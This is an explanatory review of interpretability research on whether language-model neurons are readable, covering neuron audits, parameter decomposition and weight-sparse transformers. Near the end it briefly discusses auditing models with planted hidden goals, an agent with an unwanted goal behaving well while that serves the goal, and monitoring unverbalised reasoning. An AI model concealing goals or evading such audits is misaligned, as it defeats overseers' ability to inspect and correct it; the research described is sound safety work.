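For years, the standard example of a polysemantic neuron was one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, and researchers usually explained such neurons by superposition.

Language models looked even less promising. In OpenAI's 2023 project *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of a neuron in GPT-2 XL based on passages that activated it. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a passage from the explanation alone, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real activations. They could interpret only about 5,200 of the model's 307,200 neurons (1.7%), according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In the same year, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got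 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* called uninterpretable neurons a "serious roadblock" and presented learned features as a way past it. Some researchers kept studying neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for more than 100 features in seven language models, using classifiers restricted to a few neurons. It found a lot of interpretable structure, some of it in superposition.

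### A rival to superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. He had co-written *Zoom In*, the essay that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and had started OpenAI's 2023 project. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so gains if people believe networks are readable. Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

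Cammarata thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a 30 October revision clarifying that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. Cat legs fit this reading less well, but the round shapes make it more convincing, because a theme invented to fit the pictures that excite a neuron wouldn't normally also predict what suppresses it.

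His general explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out during training from what it already detects to related things. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected an arbitrary mixture. Superposition does produce arbitrary mixtures, because unrelated things can share a neuron if they rarely occur together.

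The two explanations lead to different predictions about small networks. If superposition results from a lack of space, shrinking a network should make each neuron respond to more unrelated things. Cammarata trained modified versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that this didn't happen. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars.

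The modifications were architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn. They made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original, with no change in model size or training data. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a precedent in language models, in which a different activation function substantially raised the share of neurons that people could interpret, with little or no loss in performance.

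This is good evidence that limited space doesn't make polysemantic neurons unavoidable, at least in image classifiers, but it doesn't settle why the original network was so hard to read. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons, which had grown into neighbouring concepts. He then re-examined the one circuit that *Zoom In* had presented as superposition, in which a car feature seems to spread across a set of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should read it back out, and he says that none do.

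The toy networks that store five features in two dimensions still show that superposition can happen. But their features had nothing in common, so the networks couldn't merge them into a broader concept, as an image classifier can merge two kinds of car. Cammarata's results are therefore compatible with the toy models, and they suggest that networks trained on real data can often do better by merging related features than by storing them in superposition.

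There is also evidence against neurons as the natural unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the most important principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The components gave more complete explanations, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so these results may not hold for newer architectures.

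### Gated neurons

Many recent language models use neurons that can do one job when their activation is positive and another when it is negative. Such a neuron reads the residual-stream vector x in two ways, through a gate vector g and an input vector u. Its activation is

h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The neuron then adds h times a fixed output vector w to the residual stream. This design is called SwiGLU. SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative, so g·x determines whether the gate is open.

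If g·x is 3, the gate gives 2.86. The activation is then 5.7 when u·x is 2 and −5.7 when u·x is −2, so changing the sign of u·x reverses the direction of the vector the neuron adds. If g·x is −3, the gate is nearly closed at −0.14, and the activations for the same two values of u·x shrink to −0.28 and 0.28.

Strong positive and strong negative activations can therefore occur in unrelated texts and push the output in opposite directions, so Cammarata counts each neuron's two poles separately. This is reasonable, but it also makes neurons more likely to look readable, because a neuron with a different function for each sign counts as two poles with one function each instead of one neuron with two functions. The choice hardly affects GPT-2 XL's neurons, which have no gate and whose activations never go far below zero.

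### From 2% to 90%

Three figures have circulated in the debate, and they measure different things.

| | OpenAI project, 2023 | Audit of GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Audit of Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Standard | Explanation predicts activations | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Passed | 1.7% | About 70% of a random 500 | About 90% |

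In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, another 7% or so of the poles had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

The two audits of GPT-2 XL are the most useful comparison because they examine the same network. Sampling error from drawing 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all of the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard. The published figures don't show how much each contributed. An explanation such as "text about ships" could correctly state a neuron's main meaning and still fail to predict which tokens activate it. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about the essay in his newsletter thezvi, likewise concluded that the jump from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like comparison.

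Whether a neuron has "one main job" also depends on how weak an activation can be before the judge ignores it, as Cammarata points out. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. He estimates that about 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures if only strong activations count, but the samples were small. He thinks a single score matters little and says he kept one because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

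Poor tools can also make a neuron look messier than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool missed this pattern because it used only the preceding text. In another model, a neuron for "pr" also responded to Base64 strings. When Cammarata decoded them, he found "pr" words.

A lenient judge makes the opposite mistake, accepting neurons as single-meaning when they aren't. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Some of the descriptions are elaborate, such as a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. If descriptions can be that specific, it becomes easier to write one that covers any given set of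 passages, so it's important to test them on text that the person or program writing them hasn't seen.

### Testing the descriptions

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The paper's five authors, including Cammarata, are all at Goodfire.

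They first checked how much the weak activations matter, since these are the hardest to describe. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Weak activations therefore contribute little on average, but they could still matter a lot on a few tokens. If the loss were 2 per token (a made-up figure), a rise of 2.9% would add 58 over a thousand tokens. That increase could be spread thinly across every token, or it could come from just ten tokens whose probability falls by a factor of about 330.

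Next, they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron in different contexts and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. This approach relies less on a judge's sense of which topics belong together, because two topics count as one if the network handles them in the same way. They included random directions in the same layer as baselines, because a few tidy modes would mean little if random directions had them too. They also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

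Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model used the description to predict strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the neuron's real activations recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of what could be recovered.
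- Agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is hard to pass with a merely plausible description. The first test is easier than it sounds, because even a vague description such as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one it correctly found. The second test is more demanding than the first, but the simulation still leaves a quarter of the damage unrepaired, even with only one neuron simulated at a time.

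Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the better their descriptions fit. The descriptions are therefore most reliable for the activations that matter most on ordinary text.

### What neurons write

Most studies describe a neuron by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They did this work in Anthropic's Fellows Program and read the neurons' output with the J-lens, which shows which words an activation inclines a model to say.

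One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when a prompt asks about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when one asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output is simple, because it adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. The sign matters here too, since the gate is open only for negative activations, and the neuron promotes "John" by adding −w.

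In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact.

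These results, from a team outside Goodfire, support the view that neurons are less arbitrary than they seem. They answer a narrower question than Cammarata's, because a neuron can always promote the same word even when it is unclear why it activates. Understanding the computation requires knowing both what the neuron promotes and why it activates.

### Circuits built from neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Researchers had often compared SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

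A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It estimates how much each neuron contributes by treating every nonlinear step as a linear one that gives the same result on the given input. In a gated neuron, for example, it treats SiLU(z) as z times a constant. It also halves the gradient wherever two quantities are multiplied. In the product 3 × 2 = 6, ordinary gradients would credit each factor with 6, for a total of 12, while halved gradients credit each with 3, so the total matches the product.

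With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. This matched the best results from SAE features, but didn't require a second network or introduce its reconstruction errors. The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama and found small groups of neurons that represent steps such as going from a city to its state. Changing these groups changed the model's answer. As with circuits of attention heads, a good score on a narrow set of sentence templates doesn't rule out other circuits that would do equally well.

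In such studies, a person still has to choose the task. Shilov, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) started with the neurons instead in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They used ten million prompts to find groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly mattered together, then looked into what each group does. A group passed on a new prompt if removing it substantially changed the prediction, and if keeping it while removing nearly all other neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost unchanged.

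One group of neurons leads the model to predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Six neurons, each in a different layer, account for most of this effect. For "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the group it is "crucial". Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept the six, along with four neurons that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts, and removed the other 86,006 in those layers, the median change was only 0.053.

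Removing any one of the six neurons does almost no damage, because the others compensate. Backup heads caused the same problem in GPT-2 small. Testing neurons one at a time can therefore miss a function that several of them share.

The method found thousands of groups of neurons for tasks such as closing brackets, copying names from earlier in the text, and multiplication. They cover only a small part of what the model does. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers, and the share fell to 3.3% when at least 12 layers were required. "Explained" overstates the result, because every layer outside the test kept all its neurons. Some of the remaining prompts may need larger groups, and the search may have missed suitable groups for others.

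### Larger models need more neurons

The 2.9% result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the pruning experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The table shows the results for the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

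| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold. Larger models are therefore "cleaner" by share but not by number, and the number matters more to a person trying to explain a prediction. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would need about 286,000 descriptions.

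The group also found that the original figure of 7.8% makes the Goodfire model look sparser than it is. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. If its neurons are included in the count, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If the shared expert's neurons are instead selected on the same terms as the rest, the model needs 12% of all active neurons to stay within the same loss.

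Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

None of this tests the 90% figure directly. The group has announced a labelling study that would.

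### From described neurons to an understood network

An OpenAI employee thought the essay might go down as "a major moment in scientific history", but Nanda called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A post quoted by thezvi lists Leo Gao among the interpretability researchers who considered it merely fine.

According to Hindustan Times, Nanda's main worry is that partial knowledge of neurons can't guarantee a complete picture. Neurons act together, so a description of each one may not show what a combination does. The newspaper gives a deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside one for socks.

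A more serious example is the network that adds modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues found a simple formula for about 85% of its neurons, close to the share that Goodfire reports for language models, but the formula didn't explain how the layer as a whole multiplies. To explain that in a similar network, Yip and colleagues had to look at how all the neurons work together. If this was necessary in a network with 512 neurons and one exactly defined task, it will probably be necessary in a language model too.

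Neurons are also only part of a transformer. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, so a complete list of neuron descriptions wouldn't show why a head attends to one name instead of another.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles, so the 2% to 4% left unexplained amount to about 65,000 to 130,000. Six neurons are enough to enforce a rule of grammar in Llama, so the unexplained poles could be involved in thousands of behaviours. They may turn out to be unimportant, but it would be unwise to assume that they are a random sample of what the model does. A neuron that matters only in rare situations is harder to explain because it has few clear examples in ordinary text, and those situations may be the important ones for a safety check.

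The same concern applies to neurons that do have a description. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that every description depends on the texts used to find it. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, strange tokens that trigger odd behaviour, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it tells us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

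Cammarata thinks that understanding will become easier as it accumulates, as in a crossword, because each neuron's description has to fit those of the neurons it connects to. This is a sensible reason to study the whole network rather than a few interesting parts. The connections could also expose wrong descriptions. He also suggests that neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels this highly speculative.

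Neurons are already useful, even though they are not fully understood. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods did. In November 2026, Neuronpedia put 8.6 million neurons from nine models online, which makes the same kind of data easier for other researchers to explore.

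Anthropic's interpretability researchers long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them down into components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December 2026 they had shifted their focus to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring what models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

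## Can a network be taken apart by its weights, or trained to be readable?

Researchers have done both, but only with small networks. One team split the weights of a complete 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 simple parts. Others trained small models in which the whole circuit for a task fits into one diagram. Both approaches still fail some stricter tests, and neither has been scaled close to the size of the models people use.

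### Why start from the weights?

An activation depends on the input as well as on the network, so a pattern in the activations may come from the text and reveal little about what the network computes. For example, a sparse autoencoder trained on the output of a layer that only copies its input could find thousands of features, although the layer computes none of them. Weights don't have this problem because they are the same for every input.

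Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A transcoder replaces a layer with a different kind of function, so its features don't correspond to particular weights in the original. This makes it hard to turn an explanation into a precise edit of the weights, or to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar text.

But weights don't come in obvious parts either, since there are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum of other matrices. Parameter decomposition looks for a sum with three properties:

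- Faithfulness: the parts, called components, add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component contains as little machinery as possible.

In the triangle from the toy models, for example, two neurons represent three features. The matrix that produces their activations has one column per feature, and its rows are (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87). The natural decomposition has three components, each of which keeps one column and sets the others to zero. They add up to the original matrix, and the first component alone produces the right activations for an input with only the first feature. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, gives only two parts here, and each mixes at least two features.

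### From attributions to adversaries

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), comes from Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. For each input, APD estimates how much every component contributes to the output, then runs the network again with only the k most important ones. In outline, training minimises

‖W − Σ_c P_c‖² + β D(output with W, output with the top k) + α Σ_c Σ_i σ_ci^p

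where W stands for the original weights, P_c for a component, D for the difference between two outputs, and σ_ci for the singular values of the component's matrices. The three terms correspond to the three properties. The last one favours matrices with few non-zero singular values, which are simpler. With p = 0.5, for example, one singular value of 4 costs 2, while two of 2 cost 2.8.

Every APD component takes as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), the second version of the method, therefore uses much smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix and is the product of a column vector u and a row vector v. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each subcomponent requires storing 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

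This version (SPD) also drops the fixed k. A helper network predicts the importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number m between g and 1, so an essential one stays intact while an unimportant one can take any strength. The objective becomes

‖W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ‖² + β₁ Σ_c g_c^p + β₂ D(output with W, output with Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ)

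The second term pushes all importances towards zero. The third pushes an importance back up if weakening that subcomponent changes the output.

Random strengths can miss errors that cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents affect a logit, half adding 0.1 and half subtracting 0.1. Random strengths typically shift the logit by about 0.3, but keeping the positive ones and removing the negative ones shifts it by 5. The 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues, called VPD, adds an adversary that searches for such damaging combinations during training. It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because two unrelated mechanisms can merge into one subcomponent.

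In toy networks whose mechanisms researchers already know, parameter decomposition has recovered those mechanisms even when they were in superposition, had several dimensions or did not line up with single neurons, heads or layers. Earlier work used it to find induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy copying task.

### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a 67-million-parameter model, which seems to be the largest decomposed by its weights so far. It has four layers and is a little over half the size of GPT-2 small. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents, and about 10,000 of these remained in use. On average, the model needs 205 of them for each token.

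How well the parts reproduce the model depends on what happens to the ones it supposedly doesn't need:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant ones removed | 2.94 | 12% |

A small increase in loss can mean a large drop in ability, because the last stretch of training lowers the loss only slightly. Running only the subcomponents that VPD marks as needed gives a model that performs no better than the original did after 12% of its training.

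The adversary is a harder test. After it had searched for the worst combination of strengths for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, so the altered model gave the original's likely next tokens less than half their usual probability. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, and the output had essentially nothing to do with the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every attack, but these results show that the "unimportant" parts do matter in some combinations.

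The number of parts in use does seem more stable than the number of learned features. It stayed at 6,500 to 7,000 when the researchers allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were given, splitting broad ones into narrower ones. VPD also reproduced the MLP layers better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective. In a test where a language model has to spot the odd one out among passages that activate a part, VPD's parts and the transcoders' features were about equally interpretable once the researchers ignored very low importances.

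The most interesting results concern attention, which transcoders leave out. In the model's second attention layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one subcomponent of the key matrix together direct attention to recent tokens. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens, and both have substantial weights in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens across these heads. Wang and colleagues had treated each Previous Token Head in GPT-2 small as a unit. If the mechanism is spread over several heads in that model too, a circuit diagram made of heads shows one mechanism as several separate parts.

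Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding to edit by hand the weights that affect how the model predicts emotions. This was a proof of concept, but transcoders make this kind of edit difficult. A problem from the work on neurons remains, since some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

### Training with most weights at zero

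Researchers can train a network to have fewer connections to untangle, instead of starting with an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers that write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually lowered the number over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero.

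With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, so the model has little room to spread a concept over many dimensions. A single dimension, which means nothing by itself in an ordinary transformer, can have a meaning here because rotating the stream would make zero weights nonzero. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says another advantage of having few connections is that there are no interference weights.

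To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they froze parts of the model at their average values over the training data and searched for the smallest circuit that, left unfrozen, still reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models with the same loss on the training data. Removing the circuit from an otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance on the task.

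The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) and nine connections. It works like this:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key, which determines where it attends, and the second's as its value, which determines what it copies.
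3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the type.
4. A positive result favours a double closing mark, and a negative one favours a single mark.

With made-up numbers, suppose the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens, and the query is 10. The opening mark then has an attention score of 10 and the other tokens have scores of 0, so the opening mark gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 20), or 99.9%, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs almost exactly that value.

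This account describes the implementation and leaves no MLP layers or heads unexplained. A second circuit allowed a better test because its explanation predicted a mistake. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and closes two if the average is high enough. In a list of 20 tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.1, and one gives 0.05. But if a nested list grows to 60 tokens, its two open brackets give an average of only 0.03, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

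Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The main parts of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might be able to find it without knowing the task in advance. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could find this circuit without knowing the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one by one, far more than in dense models.

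A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros do little to speed them up. At a given size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but the model worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

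### A readable circuit can still be the wrong one

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But he found that searching for the smallest circuit can produce one that the model doesn't use.

In his clearest example, the model has to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the correct pronoun, here "him". He searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model must be doing something like matching the first name, because it was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. The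 search often found circuits that used the second name instead, which gives the wrong answer on all same-gender sentences.

Drori also made up a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Learning this rule would not have helped the model in training, so the search must have assembled it from parts that do other things. In other circuits, some nodes responded to different things than they did in the full model.

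Drori set the excluded parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to averages, which Drori thinks may be more faithful. He blames the search, not the sparse training. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which the excluded parts take values from other random inputs. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen the same problem there and recommended VPD's remedy, which is to let an adversary choose which excluded parts to put back. The adversary needs restrictions, or it can break even a correct circuit by exploiting noise.

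### Eight active neurons per layer

Training a model with sparse activations takes less compute than training one with sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active on each token keep their values. They built the model so that others could test interpretability methods on a language model whose units are known.

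A language model described 100 of its neurons and then used the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The researchers then looked for the neurons behind single predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduces this prediction. Some respond to words such as "for" and "something", others to a hungry character or a name, and the last ones promote verbs and "eat". Reversing and amplifying the hunger neuron made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

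The circuit scores 0.95 for faithfulness, which here means that the circuit alone gives "eat" 95% of its original probability. Its completeness score, where lower is better, is 0.2 because removing only these 11 neurons leaves "eat" with 20% of its original probability. Removing 11 random neurons instead leaves 99.8%.

Of 16 prompts, including this one, 15 reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. The weaker cases show why both scores are necessary. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but removing them leaves the word with 90% of its original probability, so the model must have other ways to predict it. The circuits also include only MLP neurons and leave all the attention heads in place, so 11 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

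Because the true neurons are known, Korznikov and colleagues could also test how well other tools recover them. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with the right number of features. The average similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest learned one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the SAE, where 1 is a perfect match. This supports using transcoders in attribution graphs, but even under these ideal conditions the match was far from exact.

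### Does a small readable model explain a large unreadable one?

Parameter decomposition works on existing networks, so its main problem is scaling to large ones. Sparse training has a more basic problem, which is that researchers end up studying a different model from the one they want to understand. A dense model may solve the same task differently, especially since sparse training penalises the spread-out solutions that make dense models hard to read.

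Gao and colleagues reply that transformers may use the same basic circuits whether they are sparse or dense, so researchers could learn from small models what to look for in large ones. The bracket mistake is some evidence for this. Sparse and dense models also tend to do badly on the same tokens, about as much as two dense models that differ only in their random initialization, but that is little evidence of how they make the predictions. The networks that add on a circle give reason for caution, because fixing their attention was enough to switch them from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm.

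Their second reply was to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention and MLP layer. Training required that either model could take over from the other partway through and still predict well. The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

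This shows that the two models' representations correspond, at least for these two hand-picked signals, but not that the dense model computes them through the same circuit. A bridge might still be useful if it were limited to one narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception. Gao and colleagues suggest this as a way to save computation, but they haven't tried it.

Korznikov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from a readable layer to an unreadable one. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers with 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones, often unrelated, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But the dense layer learned only to imitate the sparse one, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such mixtures, a claim Cammarata disputes.

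In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao hopes eventually to build a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to use the lessons from it to build a readable GPT-2. The circuits would also have to become much more complex. When leogao (2025) announced *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

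## Can goals and plans be found among a network's circuits?

In small networks that play games, researchers have found variables that act like parts of a goal or plan, and editing these variables changes what the network does. In language models, they have mostly looked for goals and habits that other researchers had planted. In tests on 56 such models, clever prompting uncovered the planted goals and habits more often than tools that read the models' internals did.

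### What would count as finding a goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established way to attribute goals to AI agents. Behaviour alone is ambiguous, because an agent that never achieves an outcome may have it as a goal but lack the ability, and an agent with an unwanted goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal.

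A reasonable standard for finding a goal inside a network has three parts:

1. An internal variable stands for an outcome.
2. The variable drives action towards that outcome in varied situations, including ones that call for different actions.
3. Editing the variable redirects behaviour towards a different outcome.

A robot that delivers parcels to room 12 might not have the room as a goal. A probe might read "room 12" from its activations only because the number is on the parcel's label. If nothing that steers the robot uses this information, editing it won't change where the robot goes. The robot might instead rely on habits, such as turning left at a potted plant, which fail when someone moves the plant. If it does have a goal, it finds another way when a corridor is blocked, and changing the 12 to a 15 in its activations sends it to room 15. The goal is the destination and the plan is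 the route, so a network could have an editable plan without an editable goal.

### Cheese in a maze

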